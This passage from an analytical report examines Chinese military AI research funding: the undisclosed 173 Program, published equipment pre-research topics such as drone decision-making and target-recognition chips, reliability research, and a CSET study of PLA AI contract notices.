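The review comes from Nanjing University of Science and Technology and covers computational imaging, in which a computer reconstructs a scene from what a sensor recorded. Researchers write a mathematical model of how light from the scene passes through the optics to the detector, then work backward from the measurements. This can recover things an ordinary camera doesn't record, such as an object's three-dimensional shape or the polarization of its light. According to Zuo and colleagues, the results depend heavily on how accurate the model is and how reliable the backward calculation is, and the review examines what deep learning can contribute. The research is dual-use because better images are useful in both microscopy and gunnery, but the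 acknowledgment doesn't connect it to any particular weapon.

The grant number, 61404150202, has the same form as the topic numbers on the 2018 list, so the field fund apparently uses a topic's number, or something close to it, as the grant number. If so, anyone with a public topic list could trace a paper back to the problem the military wanted solved. Outsiders cannot do this for a JCJQ number, because no list of 173 topics is public.

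### What other military AI grants ask for

The 173 Program's research directions are undisclosed, and published calls from other programs are the nearest substitute. SASTIND's 2018 call, for example, covered intelligent detection, autonomous control and brain-machine work. The equipment pre-research topics, which are also outside the 173 Program, are more detailed. The table shows three from 2018 and three from the 2022 list posted by Zhejiang Gongshang University.

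| Equipment pre-research topic | Year | Maximum per project (yuan) | Planned awards | One of the targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modeling combat behavior | 2018 | 500,000 | 3 | Equipment that adapts its decisions by learning |
| Fast decisions for drones in combat | 2018 | 500,000 | 3 | Models of three kinds of engagement |
| Battlefield perception | 2018 | 500,000 | 3 | More than 70% accuracy in identifying targets |
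| Turning drone video into short messages | 2022 | 5 million | 1 | At least 85% accuracy in detecting targets |
| Low-power chip for target recognition | 2022 | 7 million | 1 | At least 30 images a second |
| Finding defects in electronic parts | 2022 | 4.5 million | 1 | At least 99% accuracy |

The combat-behavior topic probably most resembles a 173 direction in military intelligence, because it is small and exploratory. Researchers were to use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually favors the actions that score well. They were also to model how a machine perceives the battlefield and use deep neural networks to produce plans of action. They would then test the approach by using it to evaluate such plans. The purpose is military, but other researchers use the same techniques for games and robots.

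The drone topic involves the same kind of decision under time pressure. The software has to judge the situation, estimate what the opponent intends and choose a response using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what someone else does. The call requires the software to make these judgments in real time but does not specify how often they must be right.

By 2022 the pre-research topics called for working prototypes. The video topic in the Zhejiang Gongshang list concerns reconnaissance drones, which may be unable to send video when an enemy is jamming communications. The proposed system would recognize what is in the video and send a description instead, using no more than 32 kilobytes a second. It has to work with ordinary, low-light and thermal cameras. The required score for the descriptions is only 30 percent on BLEU-4, a measure of how closely machine-written text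 matches the wording of a reference text. A good description can get a low score because it uses different words from the reference.

The chip topic is for a computer that keeps watch for long periods on little power, then needs much more performance during a strike. The chip would calculate inside its memory, which saves the energy that ordinary processors use to move data back and forth. It would have to perform 50 trillion operations a second in its more precise mode and 100 trillion in its less precise mode. The intended use is clearly military, but a security camera could use the same sort of chip.

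The winner of the project on finding defects in electronic parts would train software on at least 5,000 images of cracks and other faults, test it at five defense manufacturers and give it to the industry for free. Any electronics factory would want this software. It is military research mainly because the military pays for it and defense manufacturers get it first.

These examples probably exaggerate how specific the 173 directions are. The Technical Field Fund is for new principles and methods, while most of the 2022 topics aim at equipment that has passed laboratory tests. The fund also pays less, at most 3 million yuan even for a key project, which is less than half the limit for the chip. The topics are also four to eight years old, a long time in AI, so a current 173 call may look quite different.

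### Safety and reliability

It is unclear whether the 173 Program funds research on the safety or reliability of military AI. Two of its fields, "advanced testing" and "simulation and assessment", could easily include such work, but the guide lists only their names.

Equipment pre-research funded work related to AI in 2018. One topic was how to measure the reliability of a drone swarm whose tasks and functions change during a mission, which is difficult because standard reliability methods assume a machine with a fixed job. Another was failures that arise between people and machines. The model had to include the operator's fatigue and mistakes, the machine's wear and faults, and shocks from the environment, and to show how one can trigger or suppress another. A third was how far to trust a simulation whose parts keep changing, which matters for AI because software trained in a bad simulation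 can learn the wrong behavior.

All three topics treat reliability as an engineering problem of whether the equipment will do its job and whether the user can tell beforehand. AI safety researchers also worry about other problems, such as a drone that reliably attacks the wrong kind of target, which would pass many reliability tests. Still, research on human error and misleading simulations would be useful to anyone trying to prevent accidents with military AI, whatever the sponsor's motive.

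### Grants and purchases

China's military publishes much more about the AI it buys than about the research it funds. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The study used keyword searches and language models to identify the notices, and its definition of AI was broad enough to include autonomous vehicles, virtual reality and some logistics systems.

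State-owned defense companies won the most valuable contracts. Of these companies, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won the most, with 90 contracts. But among the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. McFaul and colleagues call these "nontraditional vendors" and caution that many almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for processing and translating speech.

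Research institutions won 423 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the Seven Sons of National Defense, a group of universities with close ties to the defense industry, won 114. Some of this work appears to be research. One of the academy's institutes was to develop AI that could distinguish unusual magnetic signals, and Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm".

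Contract size doesn't separate purchases from grants either. Research institutions' contracts with a published value averaged $161,438, or a little over 1.1 million yuan, which is close to the limit for a general project from the Technical Field Fund. More than a third of their contracts had no published value, so the true average could be quite different.

These figures are based on contract notices, which appear when the military publicly buys a product or service, so they don't measure the 173 Program's AI work. The study could count every public AI purchase correctly and still miss every 173 grant, because a grant need not produce a notice. The study also leaves out classified purchases, so McFaul and colleagues don't treat it as representative even of procurement.

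The 2,090 notices with published values total $535.5 million over two years. That total comes from actual contracts, while the estimate of a few million dollars for an average 173 field comes from dividing a list of topics evenly, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of the program's size.

The trend in purchases is also a poor guide to the program. The number of notices between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent, but their counts show a rise of about 20 percent. Spending on AI products may rise because earlier research succeeded, because companies have more to sell or because commanders are under pressure to modernize. Xi has told the PLA to adopt AI faster, which would be reason enough to buy more even if the basic research budget stayed flat.

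The study is more useful for showing which institutions both do research and sell to the military. Beijing Institute of Technology is among the fifteen organizations with the most AI contracts, and it employs the materials scientist who led a 173 project. The project and the contracts may involve entirely different people, but the university has staff who know how to sell to the military, so a promising result from a 173 grant could easily reach military buyers.
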